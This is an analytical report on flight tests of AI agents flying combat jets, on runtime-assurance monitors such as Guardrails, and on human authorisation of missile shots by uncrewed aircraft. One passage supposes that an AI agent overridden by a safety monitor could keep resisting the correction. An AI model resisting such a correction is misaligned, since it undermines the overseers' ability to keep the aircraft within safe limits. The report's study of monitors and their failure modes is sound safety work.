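Saab has since announced that it trains its own agents. Airforce Technology reported that one of them controlled a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reported that the agents had been flying on the Gripen E for around two years by November 2026, which would mean they flew before Centaur. NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, relaying the trade publication FlightGlobal, reported instead that Saab had spent two years developing them.

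Even if AIN is right, an agent may not have been at the controls throughout the two years of flights. The tasks AIN listed include battle damage assessment (working out whether a strike destroyed its target), which an agent can do while a person flies.

Nilsson told journalists on 30 October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the only obstacle was how quickly the Swedish air force and procurement agency could absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years". But according to UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects*, he also described the main task of Saab's training programme as turning successful flights into a reliable capability. These statements are hard to reconcile. If reliability is still the task, the agents may be ready for an air force to try out, but they are not yet ready for it to depend on. Saab released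 no flight counts or failure rates that would help show whether the agents are reliable enough to deploy.

Saab says a new computing centre lets it simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in an hour, equivalent to more than 100,000 years of flying. Its earlier computers could run the test 1,200 times in an hour.

### Dodging missiles that are not there

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) described Have Remy, a project in California in which company engineers and students at the Air Force's test pilot school trained an agent to evade missiles and then flew it on the X-62A. Lockheed Martin had been a partner in Air Combat Evolution, but this was the first time one of its own AI systems had directly controlled the aircraft.

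The agent flew a real aircraft against simulated missiles. Evading a missile pushes a jet towards its performance limits, where a simulated F-16 is most likely to differ from a real one, so the flights were a demanding test of the agent's flying. They were a much weaker test of survival, because a real missile that turned more tightly than the simulation allowed could hit the jet even if the agent flew exactly as intended.

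Lockheed Martin reported over 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. A test point is one planned condition for collecting data, such as a manoeuvre that starts at a set speed and altitude, and a single flight can cover many. The company did not give the number of flights or the share of missiles the agent evaded, so "robust" could mean that the agent evaded nearly every missile, or only that the jet moved much as the simulator had predicted.

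Two parts of the method, monitoring software and quick fixes, may prove more important than the evasion itself. The students tried out software that compares how an agent flies with how it flew in simulation. If it works, it could warn a pilot that the agent has entered unfamiliar conditions before anything goes wrong. The engineers could also recreate in the simulator what they had seen in the air, then write and test a fix within hours. But engineers can reproduce a fault without understanding it, as happened with the drone interceptor's rudder swings.

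### From fed-in data to a real sensor

In the X-62A's 2023 dogfights, the agent received its opponent's position directly instead of having to find it. Chase Kohler, the test wing's chief spokesman, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that in the earlier tests, people locked onto the targets while the agent flew the plane.

The HAVE HEAT flights of April 2026 changed this. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft without sending out a signal. Using the pod's data, an agent intercepted a crewed T-38 trainer 27 times over eight flights, and Kohler said that the AI locked onto the targets itself. (A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested software limits on what an agent may do.)

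An infrared sensor measures direction well, but by itself it does not measure distance. A heat source that drifts across the view at about half a degree per second could be a jet 10 miles away with a crossing speed of 300 miles per hour, or one 20 miles away with a crossing speed of 600. An agent that is fed the target's position knows which it is, but an agent with only infrared angles has to work out the distance, for example by turning and observing how the angle changes. A turn that looks wasteful on a map may therefore be the right move.

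When the agent relies on a real sensor instead of position data fed to it, its flying also affects the information it receives. A hard turn can take the target out of view, and the agent must then act on an old estimate until it finds the target again. Errors can compound because a poor estimate leads to a poor turn, which worsens the view. Training on perfect data gives an agent no reason to learn to avoid this, since the opponent's position keeps arriving however the jet flies.

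Lockheed Martin wrote that the pod tracked the T-38 and fed data to the agent, so the pod probably did much of the difficult processing, and the agent most likely received a track rather than raw infrared images. The company called the infrared feeds classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how noisy the data was or whether it included an estimate of distance.

Lockheed Martin also used "intercept" narrowly, to mean flying the jet into a suitable tactical position, not firing a weapon. The flights were good evidence that an agent can steer by a real sensor, but much less evidence that it can pick out an enemy among airliners, friendly jets and decoys, because the test team had arranged for the T-38 to be there.

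HAVE HEAT was a first for the X-62A but not for AI-flown fighters in general. Centaur had tracked a real jet with the Gripen's sensors ten months earlier, although an early-warning aircraft helped in at least some runs.

The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with a radar called PhantomStrike. Kohler expected installation, ground tests and some limited flights by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests in early 2027. Radar measures distance directly, which removes one of the main difficulties of infrared, but it also sends out a signal that an enemy can detect and jam.

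### VENOM and the move to ordinary F-16s

The Air Force has only one X-62A, so it can test a limited number of agents and cannot fly several test jets together. The VENOM programme addresses this by fitting a kit to a group of standard F-16s. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reported that pilots checked that the modified jets flew safely in June 2026, and that an AI agent took control of one in the air in July.

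The kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, according to DARPA (2026). Because the pilot can switch between human and AI control in flight, a person and an agent could fly the same scenario in the same jet on the same day. This would remove much of the chance variation that comes from comparing flights in different aircraft and weather. No campaign has yet published such a comparison.

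Pilots on these flights monitor the agent and make sure the test meets its objectives. DVIDS described a VENOM flight with one pilot aboard. A pilot who does both jobs alone has less attention for noticing that the agent is getting into trouble than one who shares them with a second crew member.

The July announcements show that the kit works, which is the purpose of a first flight, but they don't include a flight count, an opponent, a score or any description of what the agent did with the aircraft.

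DARPA will next use the VENOM jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to develop agents for multi-aircraft fights beyond visual range. It plans to fly multiple agents, make the scenarios more complex and improve its models' predictions of what happens in flight. Valpiani, who was about to step down as AIR's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern warfare, and whether people can trust it there. His remark deserves more weight than the general claims of success in the same announcement, because he ran the programme and was speaking after more than three years of AI flights.

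### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Flights | Opponent | Source of target data | Human role | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution, X-62A, 2022–23 | 21 | Crewed F-16 in the final month | Fed in; people locked onto targets | Safety pilots could disengage the agent | No use of the safety switch in the dogfights; no winner |
| Centaur, Gripen E, 2025 | 3 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight; probably simulated before | Onboard sensors, with an early-warning aircraft in support | Pilot could take over and received cues to fire | Agent completed its manoeuvres; no win rate |
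| Saab's own agents, Gripen E, announced 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published in detail | Agent controlled the jet beyond visual range |
| Have Remy, X-62A, announced February 2026 | Not published | Simulated missiles | Simulated | Student test pilots aboard | Over 100 test points; no evasion rate |
| HAVE HEAT, X-62A, April 2026 | 8 | Crewed T-38 | Onboard infrared sensor | Crew aboard; agent locked onto targets | 27 intercepts; no count of attempts |
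| VENOM, F-16, July 2026 | Not published | None reported | Not published | Pilot switches between human and AI control | Agent controlled the jet in flight |

The last column has no win rate, and a single overall figure would be of limited use because much depends on how a long-range fight starts. A jet that starts higher and faster can give its missiles more range, so an agent might win nearly every fight or lose nearly every one depending on its starting position. Saab and Helsing were right to vary the starting conditions, and publishing the outcome for each condition would show where the agent is weak.

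Failed attempts and the reasons for them are also missing. The reasons matter because a better sensor might solve the problem of losing sight of the target, but chasing the wrong aircraft is a more serious fault in a jet that may one day carry live missiles.

None of the teams reported jamming in flight. Saab and Helsing's runs without command data came closest to those conditions. According to NewsInfo.Ru, Saab also tests its own agents against interference before they fly, but it does this in simulation, where the engineers choose the interference.

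The opponents were real in three of the campaigns, but it is unclear how hard they tried to win. The F-16 in 2023 fought within a sequence that the test team had agreed on in advance, and neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force said whether the T-38 tried to escape. A team could make the test harder without making it more dangerous by giving the opposing pilot recordings of the agent's earlier fights and a few weeks to look for a weakness, while keeping the same minimum distances and safety pilot.

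## Software that keeps an AI pilot within safe limits

A safety pilot can take over from an AI agent that is about to fly into the ground, but an uncrewed jet has nobody aboard who can. Engineers can add *runtime assurance*, a separate monitor that checks the agent's commands during flight and overrides or adjusts any that would take the aircraft outside set limits.

### Why engineers check the monitor instead of the agent

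A learned agent's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, so engineers have no written rules to check for errors. Valpiani told Prince that people find such algorithms hard to scrutinise and understand.

Flight testing alone isn't a practical way to show that an AI pilot is safe enough. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand jets flying around the clock. Air forces accept more risk than airlines, but even a target of one failure per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 failure-free hours, and the count would start again whenever the software changed.

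A monitor has a much simpler job than the agent flying the aircraft, because it only has to work out whether the aircraft can still stay within its limits, not how to win a fight. Hobbs and colleagues pointed out that checking the monitor gets no harder as the agent grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when they change the agent. This would suit the US Air Force, whose suppliers expect to update mission autonomy software overnight. Hobbs and colleagues also warned that engineers still need some confidence in the agent itself, even with a monitor.

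F-16s already carry a safety monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same principle works for an AI agent, because the monitor needs only data on what the aircraft is doing and, in some designs, the next command.

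### Switching and blending

A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches a limit will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues gave the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft within the smaller set of states from which it can still recover.

The simplest design gives the agent full control until the aircraft nears the edge of the states it can recover from, then replaces the agent's commands completely with a backup manoeuvre. Some versions return control to the agent as soon as the aircraft is safe, while latched versions wait until the aircraft meets a further condition.

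The Air Current reported that the X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, they disconnect the experimental software, stabilise the aircraft and give control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they prepared the jet for AI. Bill Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in the Air Combat Evolution tests, said that after a trip things still seem to be going badly at first, "but then they slowly get better". He credited the trips with making these flights no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Safety pilots did not take over during the 2023 dogfights, but the Air Force did not report how often the automatic trips acted, so the lack of takeovers is limited evidence of the AI's reliability.

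Switching is easy to understand but abrupt, and it ends whatever the agent was doing, even if a small correction would have been enough. Other monitors adjust the agent's command gradually and leave it as much control as is safe.

Many of these rely on a *control barrier function*, a formula h that gives a positive number when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and a negative number beyond it. The monitor permits only commands that satisfy

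rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero at the limit and grows with h. A jet far from the limit may approach it quickly, but it has to approach more slowly as it gets closer, and at the limit it may not go any further. If the agent's command breaks this rule, the monitor substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Substituting a safe command works only if the aircraft can carry it out. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) kept a simulated aircraft away from other traffic and behind a geofence, a boundary that exists only in software. Their formulas did not limit how hard the aircraft could turn or accelerate. The researchers noted that simply capping the commands would lose the formal guarantee, so they tuned the monitor to keep its commands reasonable in the simulations.

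### How Guardrails works

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* by predicting a manoeuvre that the jet can fly. They believe their monitor, Guardrails, is the first based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails starts with a safety function h(x), where x is the state of the aircraft (its position, altitude, orientation, roll rate and g-load). For an altitude floor, h(x) is the current altitude minus the minimum. If several limits apply, h(x) is the smallest of the margins, so the jet counts as safe only if it meets every limit.

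The second component is a backup controller that can fly a simple escape manoeuvre from wherever the jet is. Singletary and colleagues chose a level 180-degree turn. It takes the jet away from a geofence while holding its altitude, so the same manoeuvre can keep the jet within several limits.

During flight, Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately. It records the smallest margin along the predicted path and checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state already known to be safe, such as having completed the turn. In symbols:

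h_I(x) = min { smallest h during the backup manoeuvre, h_b at its end }

Here h_b is a second safety function, which is at least zero when the final state is safe. If h_I(x) is at least zero, the jet can still escape. The states that pass this test make up the *implicit safe set*. It is called implicit because the computer only has to test the jet's current state, so nobody has to map the set's boundary in advance. Mapping it would be extremely hard for a jet described by eight variables.

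Guardrails then mixes the two sets of commands:

u = (1 − λ) · (desired command) + λ · (backup command)

λ = e^(−β · max(0, h_I))

When the margin h_I is large, λ is almost zero and the desired command from the pilot or agent passes through nearly unchanged. As the margin falls to zero, λ rises to 1, which gives the backup controller full control. A larger value of the constant β makes this handover later and more sudden.

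### A worked example

Suppose that a jet at 3,000 m is descending at 200 m/s towards a floor at 1,500 m, and that its backup manoeuvre is a pull-up that slows the descent by 20 m/s every second. The jet needs ten seconds to level off, during which it loses

v²/2a = 200²/(2 × 20) = 1,000 m

The jet would level off at 2,000 m, 500 m above the floor. Guardrails uses this 500 m margin rather than the jet's current height of 1,500 m above the floor.

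The table shows how λ rises if the jet is still descending at 200 m/s when it reaches each altitude, with β set at 0.01 per metre for illustration. The pilot's command is for a steady descent, so all the slowing comes from the backup command.

| Altitude | Lowest point if the backup starts now | Margin h_I | λ | Slowing of the descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 2,000 m | 500 m | 0.7% | 0.1 m/s² |
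| 2,800 m | 1,800 m | 300 m | 5% | 1 m/s² |
| 2,600 m | 1,600 m | 100 m | 37% | 7.4 m/s² |
| 2,550 m | 1,550 m | 50 m | 61% | 12.1 m/s² |
| 2,500 m | 1,500 m | 0 m | 100% | 20 m/s² |

A real jet under Guardrails would never reach the last row at full speed, because the blended command would already have slowed it. In this example the margin shrinks at a rate of v(1 − λ), where v is the descent speed. As λ approaches 1, this rate approaches zero, so the margin never becomes negative. If the pilot pushes the nose down further, the margin shrinks faster, but the factor (1 − λ) still brings the rate to zero at the limit.

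### Testing Guardrails in flight

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed 14 test points over five flights, in which a human pilot, rather than an AI agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, and λ remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When he turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly and he regained full control. In another test, Guardrails turned the jet parallel to a geofence and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a g-limit, and one lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break through.

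Singletary and colleagues reported success on all 14 test points. The altitude and geofence limits held, but the g-limit held only approximately. The guardrail software never commanded more than the permitted 4 g, yet the jet overshot the limit by fractions of a g. The team had treated this limit more simply than the others, by capping the command and assuming that the jet would follow it smoothly. The overshoot did no harm, and a small buffer would probably fix it, but the guarantee failed because the aircraft differed from its model.

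In the flights, blending also made the jet bounce gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control shifted back and forth. A more forceful handover would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control near the limit. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor, and it did not control the rapid losses of speed that occurred in some tests.

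Fourteen straight successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five. The stronger reason to trust Guardrails is the mathematical proof, together with flights suggesting its simplified model was accurate enough under these conditions.

The proof holds whether a person or an AI gives the commands, and having a person try to break the limits is a good test of them. But that test does not show how an AI agent would react to losing part of its control. A human pilot understands why the jet has stopped responding normally, whereas an agent trained without the monitor might never have encountered this and could keep resisting the correction or choose a poor tactic afterwards.

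HAVE HOLIDAYS, which the Air Force ran in April 2026 alongside the HAVE HEAT intercepts, came closer to testing this. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* lists the installation of a third-party agent on the X-62A and tests of "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, the agent was added to evaluate these rules. Kohler listed the two separately, so it is less certain that the agent flew under the new rules. A U.S. Air Force photo caption dates one test mission to 29 April. The Air Force has not published results or said whether anyone made the agent push against the limits, as the Guardrails pilot did. If no one did, a flight within the limits may show only that the agent would have stayed within them without the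 rules.

### What the guarantee depends on

Guardrails' guarantee depends on a correct model of the aircraft. In the worked example, suppose that damage or a heavy load limits the jet to slowing its descent by 15 m/s² instead of 20. It would then need 1,333 m to level off, so a backup manoeuvre begun at the last moment the model allowed would take it 333 m below the floor. Engineers can plan for the weaker pull-up, but the monitor will then intervene 333 m higher even when the jet is performing normally. In combat, this could keep an agent out of airspace that its opponent can use.

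Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the altimeter reads 200 m too high, the same jet will bottom out 200 m below the floor, even though every calculation was correct. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) studied this problem in a simulation where a learned policy kept about 65 delivery drones apart by changing their speed. They corrupted the satellite navigation data by up to 60 m in each direction and 2 m/s in speed, choosing the errors that best hid a coming collision.

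The study compared two remedies for faulty navigation data. Both first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with that data. One then used a barrier function to override the policy's commands, which made almost no difference. The other fed the worst-case situation to the policy and let it respond. This cut near-collisions (drones passing within 100 m of each other) by 90%, from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. But when the navigation data was accurate, the extra caution raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run.

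Zongo and Wei think the override failed because it looked only one second ahead and interrupted manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. Guardrails predicts a whole escape manoeuvre, so it may not share this weakness. The override could also only slow down, hold speed or speed up. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a monitor can intervene often without making anything safer. At its most cautious setting, with mild data errors, the override changed nearly every command and didn't help. The better remedy, however, provides no formal guarantee and relies on the policy to react sensibly.

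Engineers also have to be able to define the limit precisely. An altitude floor is easy to define, but some dangers in flight testing depend on how the aircraft will behave a few seconds later, which is uncertain. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposed a monitor for these dangers that learns from simulated flights and gives the test pilot statistically calibrated warnings. These warnings are useful, but they are weaker than a proof that the aircraft will stay safe.

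Limits on decisions are harder still. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) noted that existing monitors for self-driving cars mainly check for dangers such as collisions, not whether a high-level command leaves the car able to finish its task. This gap is more serious in monitors for combat aircraft. Suppose an agent mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy and manoeuvres behind it. The agent stays above the floor, inside the geofence and at a safe distance, so Guardrails would pass every command. An engineer could add a rule against attacking friendly aircraft, but the monitor would need to know which aircraft are friendly. If it relied on the same sensor track as the agent, it would make the same mistake.

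### Searching for the gaps

Engineers can look for such gaps before an aircraft flies. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed jet, while a monitor prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a geofence.

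The analysts started with the losses they wanted to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and listed the hazards that could lead to them. They also counted entering prohibited airspace as a loss, partly because in real operations it "might signal unintended aggression". They then drew a diagram of every signal between the people, computers and aircraft. For each signal, they considered what would happen if it came in the wrong situation, never came, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough.

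This method finds dangers that can arise even when every component works as designed. For example, the monitor might send a speed in feet per second to a computer that works in knots, which would read 400 knots as 675 knots. An engineer might also switch the monitor off and turn it back on when the aircraft is already too close to the leader, leaving the monitor no safe command to give. The analysts wrote a requirement for each case, such as a check on units or a warning before anyone restarts the monitor.

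The wingman relies on position reports from the lead aircraft, but these reports could be wrong or stop arriving. The analysts therefore required both aircraft to check whether each report was reasonable. This check should catch a sudden jump of several miles, but it could miss a false position that drifts slowly and plausibly, which is what a careful enemy would try to create.

The analysis also found that the monitor's rules did not cover the turbulent air behind a jet, which can make a following aircraft lose control. The network would train with penalties for flying there, and the safety pilot would watch for it.

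An analysis like this can't estimate how often a failure will happen, and it covers only the situation chosen for it. Have Leash assumed daylight, good weather, two aircraft in formation and no enemy. The network had no targets to choose, so the hazards did not include misidentifying one.

Many of the requirements also rely on the safety pilot, who has to take over if the monitor fails, look out of the window if the instruments are wrong, and avoid the turbulent air. Before the same network could fly an uncrewed jet, engineers would have to repeat the analysis and find another way to do each of these jobs.

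## Flights of uncrewed combat jets

People can control an uncrewed jet only by radio or through instructions they gave it in advance. The US Air Force has flown its Collaborative Combat Aircraft this way since August 2025, and Turkey, Australia and China also have uncrewed combat jets. The Air Force usually calls its aircraft "semi-autonomous", a term that covers both a jet that follows a planned route and one that works out tactics with others.

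### What changes when nobody is aboard

A safety pilot feels the jet move and can take over in a fraction of a second. A remote operator sees only what the aircraft transmits, slightly late, and any correction takes time to reach it. If the delays both ways and the operator's reaction take two seconds in total, a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 500 metres before it responds. The operator can still redirect the jet or call off its task, but only onboard software can act quickly enough to save an uncrewed jet from a bad manoeuvre close to the ground.

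The radio link is also a weakness. A direct link needs a clear line between the two antennas, so hills and the curve of the Earth can block it. A satellite or relay aircraft extends the range but adds delay and another part that can fail. An enemy can jam the link or use the transmissions to find whoever is sending them. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* reported that very strict limits on the F-22's radio emissions have made it hard for the stealth fighter to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. A pilot who wants to stay hidden has good reason to send few commands, so the uncrewed jet's software is likely to make the largest share of decisions against the most dangerous enemies.

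Engineers have to decide beforehand what the jet does if the link fails. Drones typically carry on for a short time in case the signal returns, then circle at a set point or fly home along a set route. Over an empty test range this works well. In combat every option has a cost:

- If the jet goes home as soon as it loses the signal, an enemy can remove it from the fight with a jammer.
- If it carries on with its task, nobody can call it off. In five minutes at 250 metres per second it would travel 75 kilometres.
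- If it flies a fixed route home, it may enter airspace that has become dangerous, or that belongs to another country.

A lost-link test would therefore be very informative, especially if the jet lost its link partway through a simulated attack. The Air Force mentioned no such test when it announced the February software flights and the July missile shot.

One large advantage of testing without a crew is that a crash need not kill anyone. After a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, test flights of that model resumed about six weeks later.

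### From following a plan to following a pilot

The YFQ-42A, built by General Atomics, first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October, 556 days after the company began designing it. Anduril's early flights were only semi-autonomous. Taylor (2025) reported in *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing* that the aircraft followed a mission plan and handled its own flight controls while an operator stayed on the loop. People decided where it would go, and the software worked out how to move the control surfaces and throttle to get there. These flights tested a new airframe and involved no tactical choices.

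The next tests used software from other companies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) reports that in February 2026 RTX Collins was testing its mission autonomy software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI was testing its own on the YFQ-44A. Both programs connected to the aircraft through the government-owned standard. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the tests proved that the service was not locked into a single vendor.

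The tests support that claim as it applies to connecting software to a jet, because software from outside companies ran on both airframes. They are much weaker evidence that good tactics in one jet will work in another. In Sun and Tan's simulations, the same policy won far less often in some aircraft than in others. A shared standard makes it easier to install the software on a new jet, but the Air Force would still have to test how well the jet fights with it.

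According to Shield AI, its Hivemind software handled updates during the mission and demonstrated "initial operational behaviors" on its first YFQ-44A flight (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). People could change the task in flight and the software had to adapt, which went beyond following a fixed plan. Shield AI also said Hivemind was designed to avoid moving obstacles and coordinate tactics with other aircraft, but it did not list these among the functions tested on that flight.

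The next step was to let a fighter pilot direct an uncrewed jet. Lockheed Martin and General Atomics had tried this in October 2025 with an older model, the MQ-20 Avenger. An F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct the Avenger over Nevada, through radios that L3Harris had fitted to both aircraft.

The F-22 flight with a YFQ-44A followed a year later. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that the uncrewed jet carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in response to the pilot's high-level directives. Shield AI later said the software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

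The Air Force did not publish the directives, so it is unclear how much the software decided. "Fly to this point at 30,000 feet" would leave it very little to work out, while "Protect me from the north" would require it to judge which aircraft are threats, how far away to meet them and when to turn back. Both orders are high-level compared with moving a stick. The flight is good evidence that an F-22 and a YFQ-44A can work together over a radio link, but it doesn't show that the uncrewed jet can be trusted with a vague order.

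The person commanding a CCA does not have to be in a fighter. In August 2026, five companies brought prototypes of portable CCA command posts to an Air National Guard base in Ohio, according to the U.S. Air Force. The American services also want to pass control of their uncrewed jets to one another during operations. Each handover will need a clear rule about who controls the jet, especially if the link drops halfway through.

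### Several jets at once

On 26 October 2026, several CCAs flew together under Hivemind for the first time. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reported that the formation also carried out what Shield AI called "collaborative" tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

Formation flying is easier, since each jet only has to hold its position relative to the others. Collaborative tactics can be more demanding. For example, two jets flying far apart could locate a distant aircraft by each measuring its direction and finding where the two lines cross. To do this, they have to share data quickly and confirm that both are tracking the same aircraft. If they are tracking different ones, the lines will cross where there is no aircraft.

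The number of jets, which is undisclosed, matters because every pair of jets must stay separated. Two jets form one pair, four form six, and eight form 28. A successful flight with two jets would therefore be weak evidence about a group of eight.

It is also unclear whether the software selected tactics to suit the situation or flew ones that a person had picked from a list. Selecting them would be a much larger achievement. Shield AI wrote that Hivemind enabled the aircraft to "execute" tactics, which fits either possibility.

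### Who takes the shot?

Before a jet launches a missile, someone or something has to detect an aircraft, identify it as hostile, choose it as the target, decide to fire, and fly the jet into position. The launch sequence follows, and an AIM-120 then uses its own radar to home in during the last part of its flight. If a person carries out the first four steps, the shot is remotely commanded, however much software is involved afterwards. In a shot chosen by software, the jet would pick the target and fire without a person's approval.

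Both CCA missile shots in 2026 appear to be of the first kind. Before the YFQ-44A's shot in July, the Air Force flew the jet with inert weapons to check its handling. It then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and checked in simulated conditions that the jet carried out an operator's commands precisely. This sequence makes sense only if a person gives the command to fire, as Air Force policy requires.

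Stassis reported that a company social media post called the July shot an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". This probably means something blocked the direct line between the jet and either its operator or its target. If the line to the operator was blocked, the command must have travelled through a relay. That would make the test more realistic, but the Air Force's announcement did not mention it.

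The YFQ-42A's shot in November was mechanically harder because the missile came from a bay inside the aircraft, as General Atomics announced in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). An internal bay helps the jet avoid radar detection, but the doors have to open in fast-moving air and the missile has to fall clear of the jet. A success is useful evidence about the aircraft's design but has almost no bearing on the software's judgement. Earlier flights with inert weapons had again checked that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

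Neither missile had a real aircraft as its target, but missiles in two earlier tests did. In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar announced that its Kızılelma jet had used its own radar to track a jet-powered target drone and had hit it with a Turkish air-to-air missile. In December 2025 Boeing announced that its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed in Australia, had destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120. A crewed F/A-18F supplied data on the target, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot.

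These were better tests of the chain from sensor to missile, because a real radar had to detect a real object. But a hit doesn't show that software chose the target. A person explicitly approved the MQ-28's shot, and in both tests the organisers had put the drone there as a target.

| Date | Flight | What people decided | What software decided | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YFQ-44A's first flights | Mission plan | Flight control along the planned route | No combat task reported |
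| November 2025 | Kızılelma missile shot | Not published in detail | Not published in detail | Nothing; the target was a real drone |
| December 2025 | MQ-28 missile shot | Permission to fire | Part of the positioning | Nothing; the target was a real drone |
| February 2026 | Hivemind on YFQ-44A | Mission and changes to it | How to carry out the changes | Not published |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A missile shot | Permission to fire, and limits | Launch sequence within those limits | Target |
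| October 2026 | F-22 with YFQ-44A | High-level directives | Manoeuvres | Combat tasks |
| 26 October 2026 | CCA formation | Not published | Formation flying; perhaps the choice of tactic | Not published |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A missile shot | Permission to fire, under Air Force policy | Not published | Target |

### Uncrewed jets in other countries

In *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, D'Urso (2026) reported that the MQ-28 also flew with a crewed F-15EX during a large exercise with American forces in the Pacific in 2026, and took part in a trial of refuelling and rearming at a temporary site. The Air Force unit preparing to use CCAs helped run both activities, although the MQ-28 is not part of the CCA programme. The flight shows that the MQ-28 can share airspace with a crewed fighter away from its home range. The Air Force's photographs of the two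 jets can't show whether the F-15EX crew gave the MQ-28 any orders.

European air forces are at an earlier stage. Airbus and the American company Kratos have completed the first European flight of the U740 Valkyrie, Airforce Technology reported. The US Marine Corps has already flown the American-designed Valkyrie with F-35Bs in tests of missions against air defences. The European flight is a step towards bringing the aircraft into service there, but it adds little to what is known about autonomous combat. The Netherlands sent air force personnel to watch a CCA exercise in Nevada in July 2026. Military Embedded Systems reported that the Netherlands and the United States are working on semi-autonomous aircraft that can share data regardless of who makes the airframe.

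China probably has more types of uncrewed combat jet than any European country, but it has published very little about how they work. It displayed several at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, and its air force has since released footage of one, the GJ-11, flying with crewed fighters. The parade showed only that the airframes, or models of them, exist. The footage shows that the GJ-11 can fly near other aircraft, but it could have been following a pre-programmed route or been controlled by an operator on the ground or a pilot in one of the fighters. This evidence is not enough to judge whether China leads or lags in combat autonomy.

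### How far buying has run ahead of testing

In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force still expected to choose later that year between two airframes for its first CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. On 17 June it ordered both, less than ten months after the YFQ-42A first flew and less than eight after the YFQ-44A did. (The Y marks a prototype; the production versions are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A.) The Air Force said it had awarded the contracts four months ahead of schedule and that the jets were ready for full-scale manufacturing.

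The Air Force decided to produce the jets before most of the tests that resemble combat. A CCA first fired a missile a month after the decision, and the F-22 flight and the first formation flight came four months after it. The first large exercise is only now getting under way.

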